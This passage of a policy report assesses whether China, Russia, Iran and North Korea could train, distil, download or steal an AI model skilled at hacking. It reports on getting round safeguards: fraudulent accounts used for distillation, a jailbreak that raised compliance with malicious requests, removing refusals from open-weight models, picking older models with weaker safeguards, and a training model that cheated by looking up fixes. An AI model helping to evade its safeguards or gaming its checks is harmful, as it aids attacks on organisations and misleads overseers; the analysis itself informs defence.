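Huang's idea of using more chips is more reasonable. Huawei already links 384 chips into a single system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But as more chips are linked, each spends more time waiting for data from the others, and China has to make or import the extra chips. Heffernan estimates that all the Huawei chips made since 2025 could use no more than about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. If that is right, China doesn't have enough chips to use the buildings and electricity it already has.

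The counts support Huang's conclusion that China could train one such model, although his argument about mainstream chips was wrong. The run needs under 1% of China's chips, and even the low end of ChinaTalk's April range is more than 50 times what the run needs.

The counts support his critics' view that China does not have all the compute it needs. The Institute for Progress says the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, so American developers can run far more experiments. In October, smugglers were reportedly selling a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips in China for $2.8 million, compared with about $600,000 elsewhere. Tencent's president said the November rule on renting chips "sets everyone back in China". Companies with ample compute would not pay nearly five times the normal price or worry so much about losing rented chips.

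### Russia

Woodward and Rogoyski write in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for leading AI models. Russia, Iran and North Korea share the remaining 10% with Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and everyone else. But 10% of the world's stock is a couple of million H100-equivalents, so this figure doesn't show whether any of the three has 32,000 chips.

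Russia's largest publicly documented AI clusters belong to Yandex, the country's biggest internet company. In 2021 three Yandex machines entered the international supercomputer ranking with about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips between them. Those chips have about as much computing power as 1,200 H100s, or 4% of the total in the example.

Russia has imported better chips since then, despite sanctions. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent Russia 1,111 Dell servers in five months. Each server can hold eight leading AI chips, so the shipments included about 8,900 chips if every server was full. Each chip would be roughly as fast as an H100 or somewhat faster. Nobody has shown where the servers went, and several buyers may have shared them.

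Together with Yandex's machines, that is about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A run of 10^26 FLOP on all of them would take more than nine months. If methods have improved sixfold a year, a Russian team with all the latest methods could match Mythos Preview in about three months, but Anthropic has not published its methods, and the team would have to bring every chip together in one place. Russia may also have thousands of smuggled chips that no journalist has found, so a run of this size is difficult for Russia but not clearly impossible.

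Russia has developers who train large models. In late 2025 Sber, a state-controlled bank, published a version of its GigaChat model with 702 billion parameters, 36 billion of them active. If Sber trained it on as much text as DeepSeek used for V3, training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or a thirtieth of the example's compute.

### Iran and North Korea

Iran's best-known supercomputer, Simorgh, opened in 2021 running at 0.56 petaflops. A single server with eight H100s is about as fast in the same number format. Iranian universities and companies have surely acquired some AI chips, since gaming cards and small shipments are easy to move, but there is no reliable public count. Based on what is known, Iran has far less than 1% of the chips in the example.

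Even less information is available about North Korea. Its researchers publish papers on machine learning, but there is no public evidence of a cluster of leading AI chips in the country or of a large language model trained there. The state could probably supply 36 megawatts to a project its leadership cared about.

If North Korea had to pay the same mark-up as buyers on China's black market, 32,000 H100s would cost it about $4.5 billion instead of $1 billion. The higher price is more than twice what it probably stole in cryptocurrency in 2025.

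Neither state needs a smuggling trade as large as China's. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions includes one case of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth $250 million. Three deliveries of that size would supply almost all the chips in the example. But Iran would have to protect the building housing the chips from air strikes, and both countries would have to keep them working without Nvidia's help.

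### Borrowing from an ally

China is the only likely lender of chips. It could spare 32,000 H100-equivalents without much effect on its total, and it has political reasons to help Russia in particular. At the start of 2025, Vladimir Putin ordered his government and Sber to work more closely with China on AI. No public evidence shows that China has lent any of the three states a training cluster, though a small rental from a Chinese cloud company could easily go unnoticed.

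China would also have reasons to refuse. Its own companies can't get enough chips, and a company that lent them out could lose its remaining access to American technology. The borrower would have to accept that Chinese intelligence might copy the model or see which flaws it found. North Korea and Russia both spy on China, and China spies on them.

Downloading a Chinese model and running it domestically would be much simpler for these states. At the prices used earlier, Yandex's 2021 clusters alone could run about a thousand searches the size of Anthropic's OpenBSD search each year. A weaker model would find less in each search, but Russia would not have to train a model or get chips from anyone else.

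## Training data, software tools and specialists

A state with enough chips still needs training data, software to run the model in, and people who have done such work before. Much of the data is public, and competent programmers can write the software. Experienced people are the scarcest of the three, at least for a state that wants to train a model from scratch rather than adapt a downloaded one.

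### General ability or special training

According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, Mythos Preview's hacking skill comes from its broader ability, because a model that understands complex software well enough to change it can also find its flaws. If so, training a weak model on hacking alone would not produce the same skill.

Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic doesn't publish the tasks it trains on. Finding and fixing mistakes is an ordinary part of programming, so Mythos Preview very probably practised something close to security work even if nobody meant it to. Anthropic seems to think hacking ability can be partly separated from a model's other abilities. ITPro reports that the company experimented with reducing hacking ability specifically while training a later model, Claude Opus 4.7. That model is worse at hacking than Mythos Preview, but it is also weaker overall,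 so the difference is little evidence that the experiment worked.

Some older evidence fits Anthropic's account. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) mentions an experiment in which OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4 exploited most of a set of known flaws, while eight open models of the time exploited none.

Several teams have since tried specialised training, with the best results on the narrowest tasks. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes a tiny model, with 4 billion parameters, trained only to get from an ordinary account on a Linux machine to full control by methods taught in security courses. Its success rate came close to that of Claude Opus 4.7, which succeeded every time.

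In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), a team led from Beihang University in Beijing, trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3.5 on a harder task, reproducing known flaws. The model receives a program and a description of a flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. Training nearly doubled its score and put it ahead of two larger Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7.

The most informative case is a general model from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi. The company's technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), describes training it with reinforcement learning on a mix of tasks, 68% of them programming and 4% security.

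| Task | Model | Before | After | Best American model in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over a Linux machine by textbook routes | 4-billion-parameter model | 40.8% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Reproducing known flaws, with an hour for each | Qwen 3.5 | 29.6% | 58.1% | none tested |
| Reproducing known flaws, Xiaomi's corrected version | MiMo Pro | 40.0% | 94.0% | none reported |
| Building exploits (ExploitGym) | MiMo Pro | 0.2% | 17.8% | 30.3% |
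| Building exploits, with credit for partial progress (ExploitBench) | MiMo Pro | 16.6% | 47.9% | 78.5% |

For MiMo, "before" means the previous version of the model. Its score on a difficult programming test also rose, from 19% to 72%, so the improvement in hacking can't all be attributed to the security tasks.

Xiaomi trained two sizes of the model, Pro and the smaller Flash, on the same mix of tasks. Flash reproduced known flaws as well as Pro, scoring 95%, but it scored only 25% on ExploitBench and 6% on ExploitGym, far behind Pro. Even the smaller model apparently learned to trigger flaws through security practice, while building exploits took a stronger general model. However, Xiaomi spent almost three times as much on Pro's reinforcement learning as on Flash's, so model size may not explain the whole difference.

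This supports a weaker version of Anthropic's claim. A state can't get a Mythos-class model by training a small one on security tasks, but it may not need the strongest general model either. Pro has 42 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly $10 million at $2 per chip-hour. Reinforcement learning cost another $2.6 million. Xiaomi used less than a tenth of the compute in the 10^26 example, and Pro scored 48% on a test where Mythos Preview scored 57% in CAISI's run. The two runs may have used different settings, and neither score measures how many exploits the model completed.

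Apart from any difference in skill, one argument for specialised models is that general-purpose models sometimes refuse legitimate security work. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which favours specialised models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused such work in two or three runs out of five. A state that trains its own model can choose not to train it to refuse.

### What the model practises on

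Public code is the easiest training data to get. Programmers have put enormous amounts of it online, and every developer of a large model already uses it. Records of past flaws are public too. The main international catalogue, CVE, has more than 300,000 entries. If the software is open source, anyone can usually compare the code before and after the fix.

Reinforcement learning needs practice tasks that a computer can mark. For example, a trainer could set up a copy of the hospital booking program from the start of this report with the flaw still in it, hide a random code word in one patient's letter, and ask the model to find the word. A few lines of software could check the answer, so the model could attempt the task thousands of times without anyone watching.

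Such tasks become much scarcer as they get closer to real attacks. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which automatically tests free software, has found tens of thousands of confirmed flaws, according to *MiMo-V2.6*. Another research project rebuilt more than 6,100 of these as working test cases. ExploitGym, which requires a complete exploit, has 898 tasks, and ExploitBench has 41. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 by the intended route and Opus 4.6 solved 15. A weak model would therefore have few successes to learn from on the tasks that matter most, which is another reason to start with a strong one.

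Anthropic has published a collection of practice tasks that suits North Korea particularly well. The tasks are based on past thefts from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. Models are scored by how much simulated money they steal.

Explanations of how experts find vulnerabilities are harder to obtain than records of the vulnerabilities themselves. A catalogue entry records what was wrong with a program, but rarely what led an expert to look there. *MiST* (2026), a study of training models for security, describes good cybersecurity text as scarce, and *From SFT to RL* (2026) says the same of examples of reasoning about vulnerabilities. Reliable exploits for up-to-date software are scarcer still, because their owners can sell them. In 2023 a Russian broker called Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for exploits that take over a phone,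 more than Xiaomi's two main training stages would have cost at the prices above.

AI models can now fill some of these gaps. Yang and colleagues had GLM-5.2 attempt the tasks and trained Qwen on the attempts that passed the check, so they didn't need human experts to write solutions. A cyber programme could also use its own archive of exploits, which no civilian laboratory has.

Making good tasks still takes a lot of work. Xiaomi's engineers found that some task descriptions in a widely used public set of tasks were vague or wrong, and that its check sometimes rejected correct answers. On programming tasks, their model also learned to cheat by looking up the published fix. The engineers had another AI agent search for such loopholes and closed each one it found, until it found no more.

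Xiaomi published its training software and a selection of tasks, and the Beihang team published its tasks. Russian, Iranian and North Korean engineers can download the software and both sets of tasks, so data is probably the smallest obstacle those states face.

### China's store of reported flaws

China has a source of data that the other three states lack, since its companies must report the flaws they find to the government. These reports might help it train models, but no public evidence shows that anyone has used them for that purpose.

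The store probably doesn't add much in quantity. The minimum quotas for the MSS database come to 1,955 flaws a year, and tens of thousands are already public for a model to practise on. Its advantage would be the kind of software it covers. Public practice tasks come mostly from free software, while Chinese companies also report flaws in commercial products such as firewalls and industrial equipment. Unpublished flaws would also make good tests, because a model can't have memorised the answers.

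A report under the rule must give the product's name and version, the technical features of the flaw and the harm it could do. To turn that report into a practice task for a model, a trainer would also need a working copy of the product and a way to check the model's answers. The government could demand these from Chinese manufacturers but would have a harder time getting them from foreign ones.

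The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which collects the reports, also supervises Beihang University, so sharing them with a university laboratory would take little more than an instruction. The Beihang team names only public sources for its data. Large American companies such as Google and Microsoft also have private collections, with thousands of reports about their own products and the source code for those products.

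Any edge China has here is probably small, because its intelligence services would likely gain more from using an unfixed flaw in an attack than from using it as one of thousands of training exercises.

### What a scaffold adds

Two well-known projects found real flaws well before Mythos Preview. Both relied mainly on general models inside a specialised scaffold, though people sometimes cite them as proof that specialised AI beats general models.

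DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code and found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted, plus 18 others that were already in the code. The average cost per task was about $152. Most of the systems combined commercial language models with conventional testing tools, and the teams then published their code. Google's Big Sleep gives the company's Gemini model the tools a human researcher would use. In 2024 Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a database program on most phones, and in July 2025 Google said the system had found another that attackers were about to use.

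These systems looked for flaws and did not have to build complete attacks. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview took full control in 21 of the 41 cases with the standard scaffold. No other model in the first published results took full control in any case with that scaffold, though one did in two cases with a private scaffold. In that test, a better scaffold made up for only a small part of the difference between the models.

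A spy service could also improve a model's results through smaller changes that require no training. Yang and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 written instructions on how an analyst approaches an unfamiliar program. It then solved 46.5% of the tasks in 15 minutes each, compared with 43.3% in an hour each without the instructions. Their own model scored between 46% and 58%, depending on how the scaffold shortened the record of earlier work when it got too long.

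The strongest claim for scaffolds comes from the security company AISLE, whose chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, argued in April in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that a developer's advantage comes from "the system, not the model". He gave eight small or cheap models the section of code from FreeBSD, a free operating system, that contained one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted it, including one with 3.6 billion active parameters. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight worked out the whole problem. Some coverage went further than Fort had, including a report headlined *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* (The Decoder).

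AISLE sells such a system, so it gains if customers believe that the model matters less. Another article on its website, *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*, points to small IBM models that came first and second at matching vulnerabilities to types of weakness, which is a classification task. *Antares* (2026) notes that earlier small security models do well at classification but can't navigate real software.

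The main objection to Fort's experiment is that he showed the models where to look. Mythos Preview had to find the flawed code among hundreds of files, while the small models received only the relevant part, often with a hint. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #2*, challenged the sceptics to find new flaws of the same quality on a similar budget. Fort acknowledges that his tests show the most these models could do in an automatic search, but argues that a good scaffold would narrow the search in the same way.

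A reader then noticed that one of the models also reported a flaw in the fixed code. Fort repeated the test with seven models, and they wrongly called the fixed code vulnerable in 13 of 19 runs. In a program with 10,000 functions without flaws, that rate would produce almost 7,000 false alarms. Only one model judged both versions correctly every time.

AISLE's record is better evidence than the experiment. The company says outsiders have confirmed over 180 vulnerabilities it found in more than 30 projects, including all 12 fixed in one release of the encryption software OpenSSL. So a skilled team with a good scaffold doesn't need Mythos to find serious flaws. But AISLE's staff are experts and used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so its results don't show what an ordinary government office could do with a small model. Fort also didn't test whether any of the models could finish an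 exploit.

### AI researchers and vulnerability specialists

A state needs AI researchers to design the model and the training run, and vulnerability specialists to help build practice tasks and judge what the model finds. The AI researchers matter more if the state trains a model from scratch. In its technical report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic attributes the model's jump in general ability to specific discoveries by the company's researchers, who had no meaningful help from earlier models.

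Such a team doesn't have to be huge. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution counted about 200 authors on DeepSeek's main papers up to early 2025. More than half of them had studied and worked only in China, so China no longer depends on people trained in America.

China has by far the most AI researchers of the four states. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers with papers accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. It found that 47% had taken their first degree in China, while 28% worked there and 42% worked in the United States. China's share has probably grown since then. A phone maker was able to train a model like MiMo, which suggests that the talent is spread well beyond a few laboratories.

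China's supply of people who understand both AI and security may be tighter. After the Mythos announcement, analysts in China from the consulting firm IDC complained of a shortage of high-end AI security specialists but gave no figure (their remarks are translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*). The firms that supply the MSS database must employ at least 1,190 vulnerability researchers between them. But one person can account for most of a team's best work, as Yuki Chen's career shows.

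Russia trains excellent programmers, and its universities won the main international student programming contest every year from 2012 to 2020. But the minister for digital development told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT workers, a tenth of the total, had left the country that year and not come back. The search company Yandex and the bank Sber still employ teams that train large models. Russia also has established vulnerability researchers at companies such as Positive Technologies, which the United States put under sanctions in 2021 for supporting Russian intelligence. Russia could probably assemble 200 suitable people, but it would have to take many of them from companies such as Yandex and Sber.

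Iran produces more AI talent than it keeps. In MacroPolo's earlier count, for 2019, about 3% of leading AI researchers had taken their first degree in Iran, but it was not among the main countries where leading researchers worked. The government could try to persuade some of the Iranians working abroad to return, but the collapsing economy and air strikes make that difficult.

The only figures for North Korea are for hackers. South Korea's intelligence service put their number at 8,400 in 2024, which presumably includes many people who write phishing messages or launder money. North Korea finds and trains gifted students, and a team from a Pyongyang university came eighth in the 2019 student programming contest. But contests don't give students experience of running thousands of chips for three months, and North Koreans have nowhere at home to get it.

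Adapting a downloaded model takes far fewer people. *CyberFactory* lists 13 authors, who used 256 chips for the training that nearly doubled Qwen's score. Russia has many times that many chips, and the research centre that North Korea is said to have opened in Pyongyang would have more than enough staff.

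## Records of copying: distillation, open weights and theft

A state that lacks the chips or staff for a full training run can get much of the same result by copying another developer's model. It can train a cheaper model on a leading model's answers (distillation), download a model that its developer gives away, or steal the parameters of a private model. Most of the public evidence is about distillation and comes from the American companies whose models were copied. Downloading is legal and leaves almost no record. No company or government has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a leading model.

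### How distillation works

To distil a stronger model, a copier sends it a large number of questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. The training method is the same as in pretraining, but the text is much more useful because it shows habits that the stronger model learned through expensive reinforcement learning. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run.

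Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a copier's model learns more from those steps than from the answer alone. American companies therefore hide or summarise the reasoning. A copier can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

Training on the answers costs very little. Suppose a company collects 150 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, or 150 billion tokens. Training a model as large as Xiaomi's MiMo Pro on them would take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, by the formula for training compute, and cost about $50,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Buying the answers at $25 per million tokens, a price Anthropic has charged for Claude Opus, would cost almost $4 million.

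But the copier needs a good general model to start from. Xiaomi pretrained MiMo Pro on 200 times as many tokens as in this example. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, also argues that distillation works well only above a minimum amount of compute.

### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee in writing that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so companies there reach it through resellers and false identities.

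In September Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | not accused | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
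| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | – |
| SenseTime | not accused | no figure | – |

The September figures add up to about 190 million, almost 12 times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection. The exchanges also served different purposes. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to tidy up reasoning it had already collected, while SenseTime bought other people's conversations with Claude from data sellers.

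Anthropic says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers rarely behave like this, but readers cannot check these claims because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities are the same ones* reports that by April OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were sharing information about such campaigns.

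On 8 September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, backed the companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of these firms' strategy. They said this was happening "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered it.

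The advisory lists the American models that DeepSeek allegedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek had published V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong. Oddly, their list for Moonshot includes a model that OpenAI had released for anyone to download.

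### The replies

The accused companies have said very little. None of the three that Anthropic accused in February had answered when TechInformed reported the accusation. In September, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about the advisory, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

When American officials accused Moonshot in July, China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. After the September advisory, the ministry called the accusations baseless and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies. It also said American developers had disclosed distilling Chinese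 models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026).

The ministry is right that American companies also distil competitors' models. Elon Musk has testified that his AI company distilled OpenAI's models while developing Grok. Computer Weekly adds that the American companies are accused of training on other people's work without permission. Both points affect whether the complaint is fair, but not what Chinese models can do.

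Chinese companies have very probably copied answers from American models on a large scale. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported this separately, and Anthropic cites an article in Chinese state-owned media that called distillation the "back door" that the country's laboratories depend on. It is far less clear how much of the laboratories' progress distillation explains.

### The argument over Kimi K3

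On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. According to Fortune (2026), Moonshot said the model performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5, and one independent ranking put it first among all available models. A few days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Fable using an internal platform built to copy American models.

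Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had only come out on 1 July. He joked that if Kratsios was right, Moonshot had trained a new frontier model in 15 days and deserved a Guinness record, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, a research funder, also thought the time was too short.

Their argument is good evidence against the idea that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable, but it is weaker against the agencies' later claim that Moonshot used "significant" Fable data. ChinaTalk dates Fable's first release to June. Developers can add copied answers near the end of training, so Moonshot could have pretrained K3 months earlier and used Fable's answers only in the last few weeks.

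K3 also sometimes introduces itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests K3's training data contained a lot of Claude's writing, but it doesn't show which version of Claude wrote it or how Moonshot got it. Anthropic later said that Moonshot had secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and kept at least some of the answers for training.

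Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute, a nonprofit AI laboratory, thinks distillation mostly transfers a model's style, which would explain the wrong name. He believes matching Fable's performance requires large-scale reinforcement learning, which would be too slow and expensive to do through another company's service. He told reporters that if copying were enough, everyone could build a K3 (Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?*). Other researchers complained of a lack of evidence (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The September reports then gave more numbers, but none that would let an outsider measure Fable's contribution to K3.

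Anthropic thinks the United States could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped both distillation and China's illicit access to chips. Hancock expects Chinese progress would slow but continue without American models to learn from.

### Does hacking skill come across?

K3 did much worse at building exploits than its general scores would suggest. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as an explanation. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would get plenty of examples of ordinary programming but hardly any of exploits.

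Z.ai's experience fits this explanation. According to Anthropic, the company tried to copy hacking skills from Fable before releasing GLM-5.3 in August, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. This account makes Anthropic's newest product look good, but Anthropic also admits that Z.ai got some use out of an older one.

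In its own experiments, however, Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain dangerous cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about hacking, because better reasoning helps with almost any task. If that is right, the lack of exploits in Claude's answers can't fully explain K3's weakness. Moonshot may have given K3 little practice at building exploits. GLM-5.2 scored even lower than K3, so the weakness was not unique to Moonshot.

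Both explanations may be partly right. Copied reasoning could have helped K3 with the one simulated network attack it completed, while writing browser exploits, which it never finished, may need special practice.

GLM-5.3 is the more important case because it came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Z.ai turned public records of vulnerabilities into hacking puzzles and had the other American company's model solve them, using Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. GLM-5.2 had completed no exploits in the British and American tests, but GLM-5.3 completed dozens in Anthropic's. The improvement came soon after the copying, but Z.ai could also have used the same puzzles for reinforcement learning without help from either model. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 Z.ai had also collected billions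 of tokens from Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to improve its models' reasoning.

A small number of copied solutions might add more hacking ability than millions of ordinary exchanges. A few thousand examples from a stronger model would give a weak one the successes it lacks, and reinforcement learning could then improve it further, perhaps past the model it copied. The number of exchanges cited in an accusation is therefore a poor measure of how much hacking ability the copier gained.

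Copying also makes estimates of training costs less reliable. Xiaomi's MiMo Pro is fairly good at exploits and was trained with about $13 million of compute. That figure excludes the value of the training data that Anthropic caught Xiaomi collecting from Claude in the spring. A state that followed Xiaomi's published methods without data from Claude might get a weaker model.

### Open-weight models on a state's own machines

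A state that downloads an open-weight model can train it further, remove its tendency to refuse requests, and run it on computers with no connection to the internet. The developer can't see how the state uses the model or cut off access to it.

The safeguards on these models were often weak to begin with. In a CAISI test cited by Anthropic, an earlier DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Refusals don't always stop hackers who rent a model either. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a fairly unskilled hacker in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The two models objected a total of ten times in more than 1,000 sessions.

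A spy service that rents a Chinese model has less secrecy than one that runs its own copy. Anthropic found that DeepSeek and Moonshot had both quietly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Some of DeepSeek's came from a person handling data from an agency of the Russian defence ministry, and they contained valid passwords for a government database. A Moonshot user, probably from the Chinese military, sent surveillance footage. Both users thought they were using a Chinese model, but an American company could read what they sent.

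Open-weight models matter most for Russia, Iran and North Korea. None of them has a developer that can compete with Z.ai or Moonshot, but they can download the models Z.ai publishes on the day of release. China's government can ask its own companies for a model before release, and Anthropic says China's military is already buying DeepSeek models for uses that include offensive cyber operations.

They would need very few chips to run one copy of it. If each of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up one byte, the model fills 2.8 terabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 35 of them could hold the model, and five standard eight-chip servers would have some memory to spare for processing. At $30,000 a chip, those 40 chips would cost $1.2 million, less than a thousandth of what North Korea probably stole in cryptocurrency in 2025. A large search for zero-days would take many copies or a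 long time.

GLM-5.3 is still the best open-weight model for hacking in the published tests. When it came out in August, it matched leading models from four to seven months earlier, depending on the test. It has not improved since, so a state using it in December 2026 has the capability that leading models had eight to 11 months before. If the length of task that leading models can handle still doubles every 4.7 months, they can now handle tasks three to five times as long as GLM-5.3 can. The gap will shrink when a Chinese company releases a better open-weight model.

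That is too old for a state that wants to beat the best-defended American companies, but it's good enough for many other targets. Uren calls keeping such models away from hostile users "an unwinnable battle" and thinks governments should focus on defence. He wrote this in June, when no open-weight model could build a browser exploit.

### Are Chinese developers holding models back?

There were signs in 2026 that the supply of open-weight models might end. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models private. ChinaTalk attributes this mainly to money, since a company can't charge much for a model it gives away. According to Reuters, the limits that regulators were considering in July included barring the public release of powerful future models. Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that month that openness brought benefits, but that China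 had to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

Chinese companies have nevertheless published their models or promised to. Moonshot launched K3 in July with a promise to publish its parameters, apparently without close government scrutiny. Three days later Alibaba promised to do the same with a model of 2.4 trillion parameters. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. In September the Commerce Ministry was still presenting China's open models as a gift to the world. So far, no public rule bars Chinese companies from releasing a model on the grounds that it is good at hacking.

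If Beijing did impose one, Russia, Iran and North Korea would keep every model they had already downloaded, but those models would slowly fall further behind. To get a newer model, they would have to ask China for it, wait for another country to release an open one, or steal one.

### Stealing a model

A thief who copies a model's parameters gets the full trained model without the safeguards that run outside it. Of the three routes, only theft can provide a model that the developer never puts on general sale. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use.

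The usual scale for measuring protection comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. A company reaches a level if it can probably stop the attackers assigned to that level.

| RAND level | Attackers | Roughly what they can put into one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | one person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | one person, several weeks, $10,000 |
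| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | The same states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from government security agencies. Anthropic repeated that judgement in the February 2026 version of its safety policy. It said it had introduced more than 100 controls when it strengthened its security in May 2025, but its policy at the time did not cover attacks by state programmes that specifically target the company or by the most sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended only level 2 for a model that could make serious cyber attacks much cheaper.

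Companies have reasons to keep the details of their defences secret, so outsiders can't confidently place them on the scale. But the policies suggest that in 2025 the developers did not count on stopping a determined state.

Stealing a model can cost far less than training one. A level 4 operation costs up to $10 million, while the example training run costs $140 million, or $280–700 million with experiments. A capable state could therefore steal a model from a company at level 3 for a few per cent of the cost of developing one. If the company reached level 4, the state would need a level 5 operation, which costs up to $1 billion and could exceed the cost of training. The budgets for these operations are rough figures from 2024 and leave out the agencies, tools and trained staff that a state already has. Models like Mythos may have made hacking cheaper since then.

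If stealing a model takes a year, the developer may have replaced it by the time the thieves get in. The state would then have to make the stolen model work on its own chips without the developer's software.

The known cases fall short of this. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with selected researchers, and within days somebody posted the parameters online. The same year, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and read discussions about its technology, but reportedly didn't reach the systems where it builds its models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was working with Chinese companies. He copied files for about a year.

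Ding's case shows that an insider can take valuable secrets from a leading developer without anyone noticing for months. He might not have been able to take a model, which is thousands of times larger than a collection of documents and easier to guard. The lack of a confirmed case of model theft is only mildly reassuring, because a victim might never discover a theft or might keep quiet about it.

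### Which route suits which state

Distillation suits China best because it has companies with strong models and enough chips to train on what they copy. Its spy services could benefit from this copying without taking part. They would have more reason to steal a model like Mythos, which Chinese companies can't use through ordinary accounts.

Russia's obvious choice is to download an open-weight model. Sber could try distillation, since it has trained a large model, but no American company has publicly accused a Russian developer of copying on the scale alleged against Chinese developers. The SVR, which carried out the SolarWinds operation, is one of the few intelligence services that could plausibly try to steal a model.

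North Korea could run an open-weight model on a few servers, and its remote workers might give it a route into an AI company, which Iran doesn't have. Iran has the strongest reason to rely on downloaded models, because air strikes would threaten a training centre much more than five servers, which fit in an ordinary room and are easy to move.

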